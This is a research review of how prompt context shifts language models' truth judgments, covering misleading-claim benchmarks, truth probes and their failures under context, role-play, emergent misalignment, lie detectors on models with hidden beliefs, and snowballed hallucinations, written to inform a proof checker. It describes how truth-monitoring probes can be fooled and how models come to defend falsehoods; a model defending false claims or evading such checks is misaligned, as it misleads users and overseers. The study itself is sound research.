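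A model's accuracy on the original questions was a poor predictor of how well it resisted false claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro, at high reasoning effort, got 83.5% of the original questions right but lost 65.0% of those correct answers after a false claim. GPT-5.4, at medium effort, got 81.3% right and lost 36.1%. More reasoning slightly reduced the losses in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised them from 37.5% to 54.0% in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, even though that model's accuracy on the original questions improved.

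Another version of the test gave the models a true statement for the right option and a false one for every wrong option. Average accuracy was then 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text, although 18.7% of the originally right answers became wrong. A single one-sided claim lowered accuracy much more than this mixture did. This is a concern for checking proofs, because the sentences in a proof are usually all chosen to support the same conclusion.

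Models lost 69.5% of their right answers when the claim appeared to come from a guideline or other clinical authority, 65.2% when it had no stated source, and 18.5% when it appeared to come from a patient. Premises in a proof rarely name a source, so a model may give them nearly as much weight as a claim from an authority.

Some of the drop in accuracy may not reflect model errors. Clinicians and medical researchers reviewed 89 of the altered questions and weren't satisfied that the original answer was still right in about one in six.

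### A bare assertion against fabricated evidence

The false claims in MedMisBench all gave some medical reason for a wrong answer. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested misleading context that gave no reason. It added one sentence after the answer options in the 8,627 MedMisBench questions that test medical reasoning.

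In one condition, the sentence was the benchmark's fabricated evidence, such as "Segment VIII is functionally integrated with the left hepatic ductal drainage system." In another, it was a bare assertion naming the same wrong option, such as "The correct answer is D." R1-14B and gpt-oss-120b in the table below are open models. All three models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Added sentence | Right answer | Wrong option that the sentence supported |
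|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | None | 47.4% | 12.0% |
| | Fabricated evidence | 19.6% | 62.8% |
| | Bare assertion | 13.4% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 66.4% | 8.1% |
| | Fabricated evidence | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| | Bare assertion | 29.5% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 78.1% | 5.2% |
| | Fabricated evidence | 65.3% | 21.5% |
| | Bare assertion | 44.0% | 48.6% |

The bare assertion was more effective in every model, and the gap was largest in the strongest one. One possible reason is that a model can check a false claim about the liver against what it learned in training, but "The correct answer is D" gives it nothing to check. The sentence also resembles an answer key, which is usually right. "Bare assertion" here means a statement about which answer is correct, rather than a flat claim about the world such as "Copper does not conduct electricity."

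Contextual entrainment, the tendency to repeat words from the prompt, can explain little of this effect in GPT-5.4. "The correct answer is A" and "The patient states that the correct answer is A" both contain the option letter, but the version without a source raised how often GPT-5.4 chose the named option by 53 points, while the patient's version raised it by only 4. A version citing a guideline raised it by 71 points. The comparison is imperfect because each kind of source appeared with different questions.

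The source of a claim may also explain what looks like an effect of its content. Zhou and colleagues found that claims built on an irrelevant clinical detail overturned only 20.9% of correct answers, while made-up exceptions to medical rules overturned 64.1%. By Linzmayer and Elhadad's count, 83% of the irrelevant-detail claims in their set came from patients, but only 21% of the made-up exceptions did. The models may have discounted the irrelevant-detail claims more because they came from patients than because the detail was irrelevant.

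Linzmayer and Elhadad also checked how often answers change by chance. On 444 questions that R1-14B had answered correctly, asking again with no added sentence gave a wrong answer 20.5% of the time. The rate rose to 73.9% with fabricated evidence and 87.6% with a bare assertion. The added sentences clearly had a large effect, but a study that asks each question only once in each condition will count some ordinary variation as flips. This variation could account for part of the 18.7% of right answers lost when prompts included claims for every option.

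### True statements that point the wrong way

These medical studies recorded which answer a model chose after an added claim, but not whether it would have judged the claim true. *TruthTrap* (Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about Iran, in Farsi and English, each with an explanation that establishes the correct answer and a hint that is true but misleading. The researchers checked the explanations and hints against Wikipedia.

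One question asks which country the writer Mohammad Ali Jamalzadeh's first wife came from. The answer is Switzerland. The hint is that he married a German student in 1931, which is true, but she was his second wife.

In English, the nine models averaged about 48% accuracy with no added text, 97% with the explanation and 23% with the hint. They chose the option the hint suggested about two-thirds of the time, compared with 23% before they saw it. The Farsi results were similar.

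Shafiei and colleagues also showed the models each hint alone and asked whether it was true, false or uncertain. Every hint was true, but on average the models labeled only about 41% of the English hints true, 12% false and 47% uncertain. Mistral Small labeled just 11% true, but when the same hints appeared beside the questions, it chose the option they suggested 69% of the time.

Judging a hint false when it was shown alone didn't make a model less likely to be swayed by it. In English, adding a hint changed the model's answer in 38% of cases when the model had called the hint true, 44% when it had called it false, and 50% when it had been uncertain. A likely explanation is that a model unsure about an obscure hint is also unsure about the related question, so its answer is easier to change. A hint the model already knows also gives it no new information.

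A checker therefore can't use an isolated verdict of "uncertain" to predict whether the model will ignore a statement in context. Such a verdict may even be a sign that the statement will have more influence. These statements were true and the isolated verdicts were often wrong, so this is different from a model failing to notice a lie.

Following a hint was sometimes reasonable. The prompt introduced it with "Here is a piece of information", which suggests it is relevant, and the models didn't know the answers to about half of the questions anyway. Someone who had never heard of Jamalzadeh might reasonably guess Germany after reading about a German wife. But accuracy fell by 25 percentage points overall, so the hints must also have changed many answers that the models had got right without them.

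### Text that only takes up space

Irrelevant text can make a model less accurate even when it suggests no answer. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi et al., 2023) found that models of the time solved fewer school arithmetic problems when an irrelevant sentence was added. The position of relevant text can also matter. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) reported that models did best when the key evidence was near the beginning or end of a long prompt and often underused evidence in the middle. A true supporting fact might therefore help less in the middle of a long argument than next to the question.

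Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tried to separate the length of a conversation from its content. They took 999 questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions, and let three small open models answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". These were the results with no earlier conversation:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 19% | 10% |
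| Phi-4-mini | 61% | 38% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 44% | 42% |

They then asked the same questions at the end of conversations of 6, 11, 16 and 21 turns. The earlier turns held one of four kinds of talk:

- procedural exchanges with no bearing on the question
- talk about subjects closely related to the question
- similar talk about things with invented names
- talk about invented things that also pushed the model towards the wrong answer

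The next table shows how each model's answers changed as the conversation grew. "More accurate" means the ratio of right to wrong answers rose, excluding "I don't know" answers.

| Earlier talk | Phi-4-mini | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | More accurate, abstained more | More accurate, abstained less | More accurate, abstained more |
| Related subjects | More accurate, abstained more | More accurate, abstained more | No change in accuracy, abstained less |
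| Invented names | More accurate, abstained more | More accurate, abstained more | No change in accuracy, abstained less |
| Misleading | More accurate, abstained more | No change in accuracy, abstained more | Less accurate, abstained less |

Accuracy rose as the conversation got longer in eight of the twelve combinations, didn't clearly change in three, and fell in one. At first, though, procedural talk made Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5 less accurate, and misleading talk did the same to Phi-4-mini. Accuracy in these cases then improved as the conversation got longer.

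Only Qwen2.5 under misleading talk showed a fall in both accuracy and abstention as the conversation grew longer. Neergaard and colleagues see this as the main safety concern, because the model gave more wrong answers when it could have abstained. The loss of accuracy was small, with a coefficient of −0.015 in log-odds per unit of length. Even if a unit is one turn, another twenty turns would reduce the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by only about a quarter.

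The model that did best without a conversation was thus the only one that misleading conversation made steadily less accurate. Someone designing a checker couldn't have predicted that from the model's score on isolated questions. The test used only three models, all small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for others. The test does show the value of an "I don't know" option, since two models that stay equally accurate in a misleading conversation may differ in how often they decline to answer.

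### Debates and long reading

Longer contexts can also contain real arguments. Geng and colleagues asked models the same questions before and after the models debated another model, faced a model trying to persuade them, read long texts or did research on the web. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed. The persuasion column covers only attempts that relied on information, one of the study's five persuasion techniques.

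| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The debates and persuasion attempts covered moral dilemmas and requests that one model would accept and another would refuse. The reading and research tests used 51 political questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The reading material was up to 80,000 words long. Because the topics differed, the columns don't show that debate is inherently more powerful than reading.

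GPT-5 changed its position very often after debate but almost never (1.7%) after research. The low rate after research suggests that random variation between runs is unlikely to explain much of the change after debate, although the debate and research questions were different. Each model also had to defend a side in the debates, so its own arguments became part of the context. A later section covers that influence.

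The effect didn't always grow steadily with more text. In persuasion tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, most changes in stated position came in the early rounds, but the models' choices of action, such as which tool to use for a task, kept changing as the conversation went on. Longer reading of conservative political texts generally produced larger shifts, while the effect of progressive texts tended to appear early.

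A changed answer to a moral or political question isn't necessarily a mistake. A good argument should be able to change a considered opinion, and these questions have no agreed answer to judge the change against. The percentages would be a poor estimate of how often a debate could persuade a model to reject an established fact, such as that copper conducts electricity. They do show that a model's verdict may change over a long session, which matters when a checker works through many arguments in a single conversation.

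### When a checker should defer to the prompt

Users often want a model to accept what they tell it. If someone writes that their office moved to Leeds last month, the model has no better source, and an assistant that kept giving the old address would be unhelpful. Accepting statements in the prompt makes models easy to mislead, but it also lets them use good evidence. Shafiei and colleagues' explanations roughly doubled accuracy, even though the models had often failed to recognise those explanations as true in isolation. When Linzmayer and Elhadad pointed three models to the right option instead of a wrong one, with either evidence or a bare assertion, all three models chose it more than 88% of the time.

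A model that ignored every statement it couldn't confirm would lose these benefits. It also couldn't follow a story, a hypothetical or a correction to outdated information. On this view, a high context-following rate partly measures how well a model does what people ask.

The argument for deference is much weaker when the task is to check general facts. The model has probably read many times in training that, for example, "A magnet will stick to magnetic metals". Another unsupported sentence adds little evidence for such a premise, and none if it comes from the same untested argument, so accepting the premise because a neighbouring sentence asserts it does not check whether it is true.

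A proof often contains both kinds of claim. "The buckle in the photo is steel" depends on information found only in the context, so a model given that sentence alone should be uncertain. "Steel is magnetic" is a general claim that the model should judge from its training. The checker could therefore state the trusted claims about the particular case as facts and test the general premises without the rest of the argument.

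If the neighbouring sentences have to stay, presenting them differently can probably reduce their influence. Labelling them as unverified claims would be a sensible precaution, since models gave much less weight to a patient's claim than to the same kind of claim with no source. Rewriting commands and emotional appeals as plain statements would remove wording that persuades without evidence. Neither measure has been tested directly on proofs, and too strong a label might also make the model discount true premises.

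Warnings have only a modest effect. When Zhou and colleagues told three models that the added medical context might be false or misleading, the share of right answers they lost fell by 10 to 14 points. Search had a much larger effect on a strong model. On a set of especially hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 81.5% of its right answers to a false claim without search and 16.1% with it. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% with search, so a weaker model may find outside evidence and still give an answer based on the false claim in its prompt.

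## How context moves the model's internal signals of truth

A model that answers "yes" after reading a false claim may have come to treat the claim as true, or it may be agreeing with the text while its internal calculations still mark the claim as false. The answer is the same in both cases, so some researchers try to read the model's assessment from the numbers it computes before answering. If those numbers reliably indicated what is true regardless of context, a checker could assess a premise within its proof without the surrounding text swaying the verdict.

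### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token, and returns a score for how true a statement seems to be. The simplest kind takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many statements known to be true or false, and record the activations at the last token of each, at one chosen layer.
2. Average the activations of the true statements, then those of the false ones.
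3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, θ, is the truth direction.
4. For a new statement, subtract the overall average from its activations to get **x**, then compute p(**x**) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·**x**)).

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The truth direction is (2, −1) and the overall average is (2, 1.5). Subtracting that average from a new statement at (2.5, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5), so θ·**x** is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, and the score is 0.82. Another common probe uses logistic regression to search for the direction that best separates the labelled examples.

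Researchers read the model's internal activations at the last token of a statement because only that token can reflect the whole statement. But those activations, like the verdict the model outputs, can also reflect everything that came before the statement.

Patterns in training text may explain why context affects a probe's score. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that can distinguish true statements from false ones should therefore predict text better, and a one-layer toy model trained on text with this pattern did develop a truth direction. If large models acquire theirs in the same way, the signal partly serves to track what kind of text the model is reading.

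### The daylight question

Schouten and colleagues measured how much context moves such scores in two Llama 2 models and two versions of OLMo-7B. Their main dataset was EntailmentBank, which pairs school science questions with premises that support the right answer. One prompt ran like this:

- Question: "In New York, the shortest period of daylight occurs during? (A) December (B) June"
- Premise: The statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is correct.
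- Premise: The statement "December is during the winter for New York" is correct.
- Hypothesis: Answering the question with "(A) December" is correct.

The premises support the hypothesis about December and contradict the matching one about June. The researchers wrote each hypothesis twice, ending once in "correct" and once in "incorrect", and read the activations at that last word. They then averaged the score for the "correct" version with one minus the score for the "incorrect" version.

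They define the premise effect as the hypothesis's score with the premises minus its score without them. It is a context shift measured in probability. Four consistency errors compare other changes with it, each divided by the size of the premise effect:

| Error | Change to the premises | What the score should do | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted premise | Random letters replace the words | Stay where it was without premises | Any movement |
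| Unrelated premise | Other statements replace them | Stay where it was without premises | Any movement |
| Face value | "Incorrect" replaces "correct" | Lose the premise effect or reverse it | Any part of the premise effect that remains |
| Own judgment | "Incorrect" replaces "correct" | Stay where it was with the premises | Any movement |

The last two errors correspond to the two policies described in the first section. No model can fully follow both, so the two errors always add up to at least 1.

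Suppose the December hypothesis scores 0.50 alone and 0.70 with its premises, so the premise effect is 0.20. If random letters raise the score from 0.50 to 0.60, the corrupted-premise error is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. If the hypothesis scores 0.55 after premises marked "incorrect", a quarter of the premise effect remains (0.05 / 0.20). The face-value error is then 0.25, and the own-judgment error is 0.75.

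### Random letters and relevant premises

The averages are for Llama2-7b on EntailmentBank, with each probe read at its most accurate layer. Without premises, the average score was 0.49 or 0.50 in every row.

| Source of the score | Supported hypotheses, with premises | Contradicted hypotheses, with premises | Corrupted premise | Unrelated premise | Face value | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
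| The model's own output | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| Mean-difference probe, trained without premises | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Logistic probe, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| Mean-difference probe, trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| Logistic probe, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |

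On average, relevant premises moved the model's own verdict in the right direction, raising it by about 11 points or lowering it by about 12. But strings of random letters moved individual verdicts nearly as far (an error of 0.96), though not consistently towards the right answer. The logistic probe trained on activations without premises was more accurate than the model's own output (93% against 80%), but random letters affected it as much as real premises did.

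The unrelated-premise error is harder to interpret than the error with random letters, because some of the "unrelated" premises were somewhat related to the question. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, one premise was "Clouds / dusts block visible light." A sensible reader might change an answer slightly after reading that.

The paper also reports only one average for hypotheses shown without premises, and it combines the supported and contradicted ones. So part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.38 may come from information the model already had about the answers.

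The problem persisted in a bigger model, Llama2-13b, where the corrupted-premise error was 1.38 for the model's own output and 1.80 for the logistic probe trained without premises.

Training the probes on prompts that included premises lowered both errors to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the smaller model. Much of this drop came from a stronger response to relevant premises, because the errors are divided by the premise effect, which also grew. Multiplying the errors by the average premise effects roughly estimates how far random letters moved the score. That distance rose from about 14 points to 18 for the mean-difference probe and fell from about 28 to 21 for the logistic probe.

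A probe trained on prompts whose premises are all true may also be learning whether an answer fits the text. Without premises, only the model's training can make a right answer look different from a wrong one, but when the prompt contains true premises, the right answer is also the one that fits them. The probe therefore can't learn to separate truth from agreement with the prompt. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) stresses that following a false context faithfully is acceptable if the task is to report what a document implies, but not if the task is to state facts.

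In every layer of Llama2-7b where the probes did better than chance, their scores also depended on the premises. The probes therefore could not extract a verdict on the claim alone from any layer while the proof was in the prompt.

### Premises marked "incorrect"

On EntailmentBank, marking the premises "incorrect" removed most of their effect on the model's own output. Supported hypotheses scored 0.61 after affirmed premises, 0.52 after the same premises marked "incorrect", and 0.50 with no premises. The label should have this effect if the model takes the text at face value.

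The second dataset, SNLI, gave a different result. Each premise describes a picture, such as one of four children playing in water, and a hypothesis might say that the children are wet. Llama2-7b's own output gave supported hypotheses 0.57 when the description was labeled "correct" and 0.58 when it was labeled "incorrect". Ignoring the label makes little sense here, because the model has no information about the picture beyond the prompt, whereas it can rely on its training for a claim about New York. The model was probably responding to the description's words and largely disregarding the label.

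In the later layers of OLMo-7B, instruction tuning shifted the errors towards the own-judgment kind, which means that the model's scores depended more on whether the text labelled a premise correct. Schouten and colleagues infer that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment. This seems to conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that tuning usually made models more resistant to false claims. The two findings may be compatible, because an explicit label is close to an instruction and tuning teaches models to follow instructions. Schouten and colleagues' result also comes from a single pair of models.

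### Changing a premise from inside

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To test for this, Schouten and colleagues changed the activations in Llama2-13b. The prompt still marked each premise "correct", but in layers 8 to 14 they shifted the activations at that word and the full stop after it towards "false". The size of the shift was the distance between the average activations for true and false statements. They then scored the hypothesis along the same direction.

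Supported hypotheses lost up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones gained. These opposite movements are the best evidence in the experiment, because they mean the model must have combined the altered premise with its relation to the hypothesis. If the shift had only made all later text look false, both kinds of hypothesis would have fallen. The effect was smaller along the logistic probe's direction than along the mean-difference one, although the logistic probe was generally more accurate. The most accurate direction therefore isn't necessarily the one the model relies on most.

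Ten points is much less than the effect of the premises themselves, which was about 22 to 36 points for supported hypotheses on the mean-difference probe in this model. The truth direction therefore seems to carry only some of a premise's influence.

### Conversations that reverse the signal

The premises in these tests were short and usually true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested longer and stranger contexts, mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions followed by each possible answer and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a logistic probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones using general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

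The first experiment used a short exchange to tell the model that it was opposite day and show it two wrong answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as the instruction required, and the probe's readings also reversed. The probe had evidently learned something closer to "the answer called for here" than "the factual answer", although the two are the same in ordinary prompts.

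To correct for this, the researchers retrained the probe on questions asked both normally and on opposite day, so that it had to find a direction that worked in both settings. They summarised its readings with a margin:

margin = sum over questions of [score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer]

The scores are log-odds. If "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1 on a question where "No" is factual, that question adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 for "No" and 1.5 for "Yes", the same question adds −2.5, and the probe now ranks the wrong answer higher.

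The team then pasted in two conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On questions related to each conversation, the margin started positive and became negative. On general questions it stayed roughly the same. The model's answers followed a similar pattern:

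| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe's results for general facts stayed stable, so it is unlikely that long text simply broke the probe. The chakras conversation is a cleaner case than the consciousness one, because the "factual" answers about consciousness include denying that the model has subjective experience, and some philosophers would call that an open question.

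The effect didn't depend on who wrote the conversation, since the readings reversed in much the same way when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself. The readings also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model but barely changed in the 4-billion one. Fiction had much less influence. A story about a civilisation living inside the Sun hardly moved the readings on related questions, and a story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved them only somewhat more.

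Changing the activations also had unreliable effects. The researchers found a second direction, read just before the answer, and pushing the activations along it made the model more likely to say "yes". The same push made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation, but still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation.

### Belief or role

Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the model plays a role and its representations follow that role, rather than that the conversations changed what it believes. In one script, two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious. The readings switched back and forth as each side took its turn, which fits role-play better than a change in belief. In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin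 recovered much of the loss but didn't become positive again.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* that a convincing role doesn't always reverse the signal, which suggests that role-playing isn't the whole explanation. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, such as Darwin, and scored falsehoods that each character would have believed, like the claim that an invisible "aether" carries light. For comparison, they also scored falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

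A prompt describing a character was enough to make the model adopt that identity every time, but it changed the truth scores little. For all 15 characters, falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher under the prompt than ones the character would have rejected, but not high enough to fall among the true statements. Even fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. When challenged, the fine-tuned models defended these claims only 14.2% of the time, often backing down while still speaking as the character.

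Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, had a larger effect. This kind of training can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It raised the probe's scores for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. A probe can therefore detect a deeper change when there is one, which makes the small shifts under role-play more informative.

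The two studies are hard to compare directly. Sturgeon and colleagues scored bare statements written as the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues scored the model's own answers. But Sturgeon and colleagues found much the same when they placed the statements in the model's turn, so the content of the contexts more likely explains the different results. The chakras conversation discussed the same claims that the questions tested, whereas a prompt about Darwin describes a person and an era. The historical falsehoods also contradict settled science, which the model should know better than it knows chakras or its own consciousness. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by running both kinds of context on the same model and the same statements.

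### Whether the probes measured truth

Both readings assume that the probe tracked truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann had already given reasons to doubt that. They rebuilt an earlier type of probe for Meta's LLaMA 30b and trained it on statements about animals, cities and other subjects. At the model's last layer, it classified unseen scientific facts correctly 82.6% of the time. When they negated those statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy only to 52.6%.

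They argue that many properties coincide with truth on a typical set of test statements. A probe that tracks "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" or "accepted by the scientific community" could score as well on that set as one that tracks truth. Context can separate these properties from truth. A sentence from a conversation about chakras can be false, but widely believed among people who talk that way and a natural thing for the speaker to say next.

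They also argue that a probe can be accurate without measuring the model's beliefs. They imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts draw accurate information from the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. To count as a belief, the signal must also affect what the model does. Schouten and colleagues' intervention partly meets this requirement. The reversals over a conversation don't meet it, because Lampinen and colleagues measured the signal after the answer was already in the text.

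The objection about negation has weakened since 2023. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a probe that fits two directions, one for truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence is negated. On Qwen3-32B, the general direction perfectly separated true from false statements among both positive and negated sentences. This doesn't answer the broader worry that the probe tracks what is commonly believed rather than what is true, since a direction for common belief could also separate both kinds of sentences.

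Another objection applies to probes trained without labels. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search, comes from Collin Burns and colleagues. It attaches "Yes" and "No" to each question to make two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, then looks for a probe that minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term makes the two scores add up to one, as the probabilities of a claim and its denial should. The second stops the probe from scoring everything 0.5. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring both terms to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, it could score x⁺ as 1 and x⁻ as 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and swap the scores when it doesn't.

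The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training will find them, so the researchers tested separately whether it does. They asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. The accuracy of probes trained without labels fell to chance on the reviews, and many of the probes sorted the texts by the added word instead. In a more realistic version, the prompt said "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion. The researchers acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether the two opinion words matched.

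Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of these tests, so the result doesn't undermine the supervised probes that Lampinen and colleagues or Sturgeon and colleagues used. The result concerns which signal a probe learns when distracting words are present during training, whereas the conversation tests changed the readings of a probe that was already trained. But probes trained without labels also did worse in the conversation tests. When Lampinen and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search on Gemma, it often scored below chance after a conversation, even on general facts.

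The role-playing account and the doubts about probes overlap. If a probe's reading follows the role, it measures something like "the answer this speaker would endorse". For an assistant in an ordinary prompt, that is usually the true answer. The opposite-day training removed the crudest form of this confusion, but it could only train the probe to ignore that one kind of pretence. Of the three explanations, a real change of belief has the weakest evidence, at least when only the context changes. The readings reversed too easily, and nobody has shown that the model's later decisions depended on them.

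### Reading a probe instead of asking

A probe can be more accurate than a model's stated verdict, as it was on EntailmentBank, but its reading also depends on the rest of the prompt. With either method, measuring how a model judges a premise on its own requires putting the premise in a fresh prompt. A later section compares these isolated scores with scores inside a proof.

A probe trained on lone statements responds less to a relevant premise, so it seems preferable for checking general claims. A probe trained with premises may classify whatever fits the text as true, but it is probably better for claims that depend on the document, provided that its training examples include false premises. People who use a closed model can't use either kind of probe, because the developer doesn't give them the model's activations.

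Strong claims about what a model "really" believes are not yet justified. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 open models told to lie, and all four generally did better on more capable models. On 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, both probes became much less accurate. Only the detector that used another model to read the written reasoning remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This was partly because the test had selected models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning.

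Probes may be more useful as a second check. In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play tests, the defence rate rose from about 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below average to 27% for those one above. The link is weak for a single statement, but it suggests that the two methods make some different mistakes. A checker with access to the activations could score each premise both ways in a fresh prompt and send any with conflicting results to a person or a search engine.

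## Checking the model's own claims with and without its earlier text

When a model explains an answer and then checks the explanation in the same conversation, the prompt for its verdict includes its own earlier text. The model writes one token at a time and can't delete any, so an answer it gives in its first word stays in the context for everything it writes afterward. In training text, an explanation usually supports the answer it comes with, so a model that has written "No" will tend to give reasons for "No", even if the right answer is "Yes".

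In the first stage of training, a model learns to continue text that people wrote. This doesn't prepare it to continue text that it wrote itself, errors included, which it has to do when it generates an answer. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested what happens when a model commits itself too early. They used ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time, and wrote 500 yes-or-no questions of each of three kinds:

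- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime (it always was)
- whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college (none had)
- whether a list of 12 one-way flights connects two cities (it never did)

These questions all take several steps to work out, but ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time and GPT-4 95.7% of the time. To justify a wrong answer, the models also had to make a specific false claim, such as naming a factor that doesn't divide the number or a flight that isn't on the list. The researchers extracted these claims from the explanations and asked the same model about them in a new session.

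When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime, it said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 9677 is not divisible by 13. They call the false factorisation a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false claim that a model makes to fit an earlier mistake but can recognise as false when asked about it separately.

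| Questions | ChatGPT, wrong answers | ChatGPT, false claims recognised | GPT-4, wrong answers | GPT-4, false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

The recognition rates cover only false claims, so a model that usually answered "no" would score well. The experiment also changed both the context and the task, because the model wrote the claim in one session and judged it in the other. To measure how context shifted the model's verdict, the researchers would also have had to ask in the original conversation, just after the false factorisation, whether 13 was a factor.

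A second test gives some support to the idea that committing to an answer early causes the errors. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the average error rate fell to 9.4% for ChatGPT and 3.9% for GPT-4. But working through the steps also gives a model more room to calculate, so avoiding early commitment may account for only part of the improvement.

### How often one false claim follows another

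Longer answers have no single "Yes" or "No" at the start, but an early false claim might still affect later ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in four Qwen3 models answering open-ended factual prompts, with their written reasoning turned off. A Claude model with web search split each answer into separate claims and marked each one as supported or unsupported. The measure is a relative risk:

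relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

A ratio of 1 means that a false claim is no more likely after another false claim than after a true one. But the ratio can exceed 1 even if no claim influences the next. If a model gets everything wrong about an obscure subject and everything right about a famous one, its false claims will occur together. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti repeated the calculation using only mixed answers, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim.

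| Model size (parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk, mixed answers | Relative risk, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 1.93 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.25 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.85 |

The percentages are for mixed answers. The control lowered the ratio considerably, so topic difficulty explained much of the raw effect. It probably still explains some of what remains, because one mixed answer can have one false claim in ten and another can have nine in ten.

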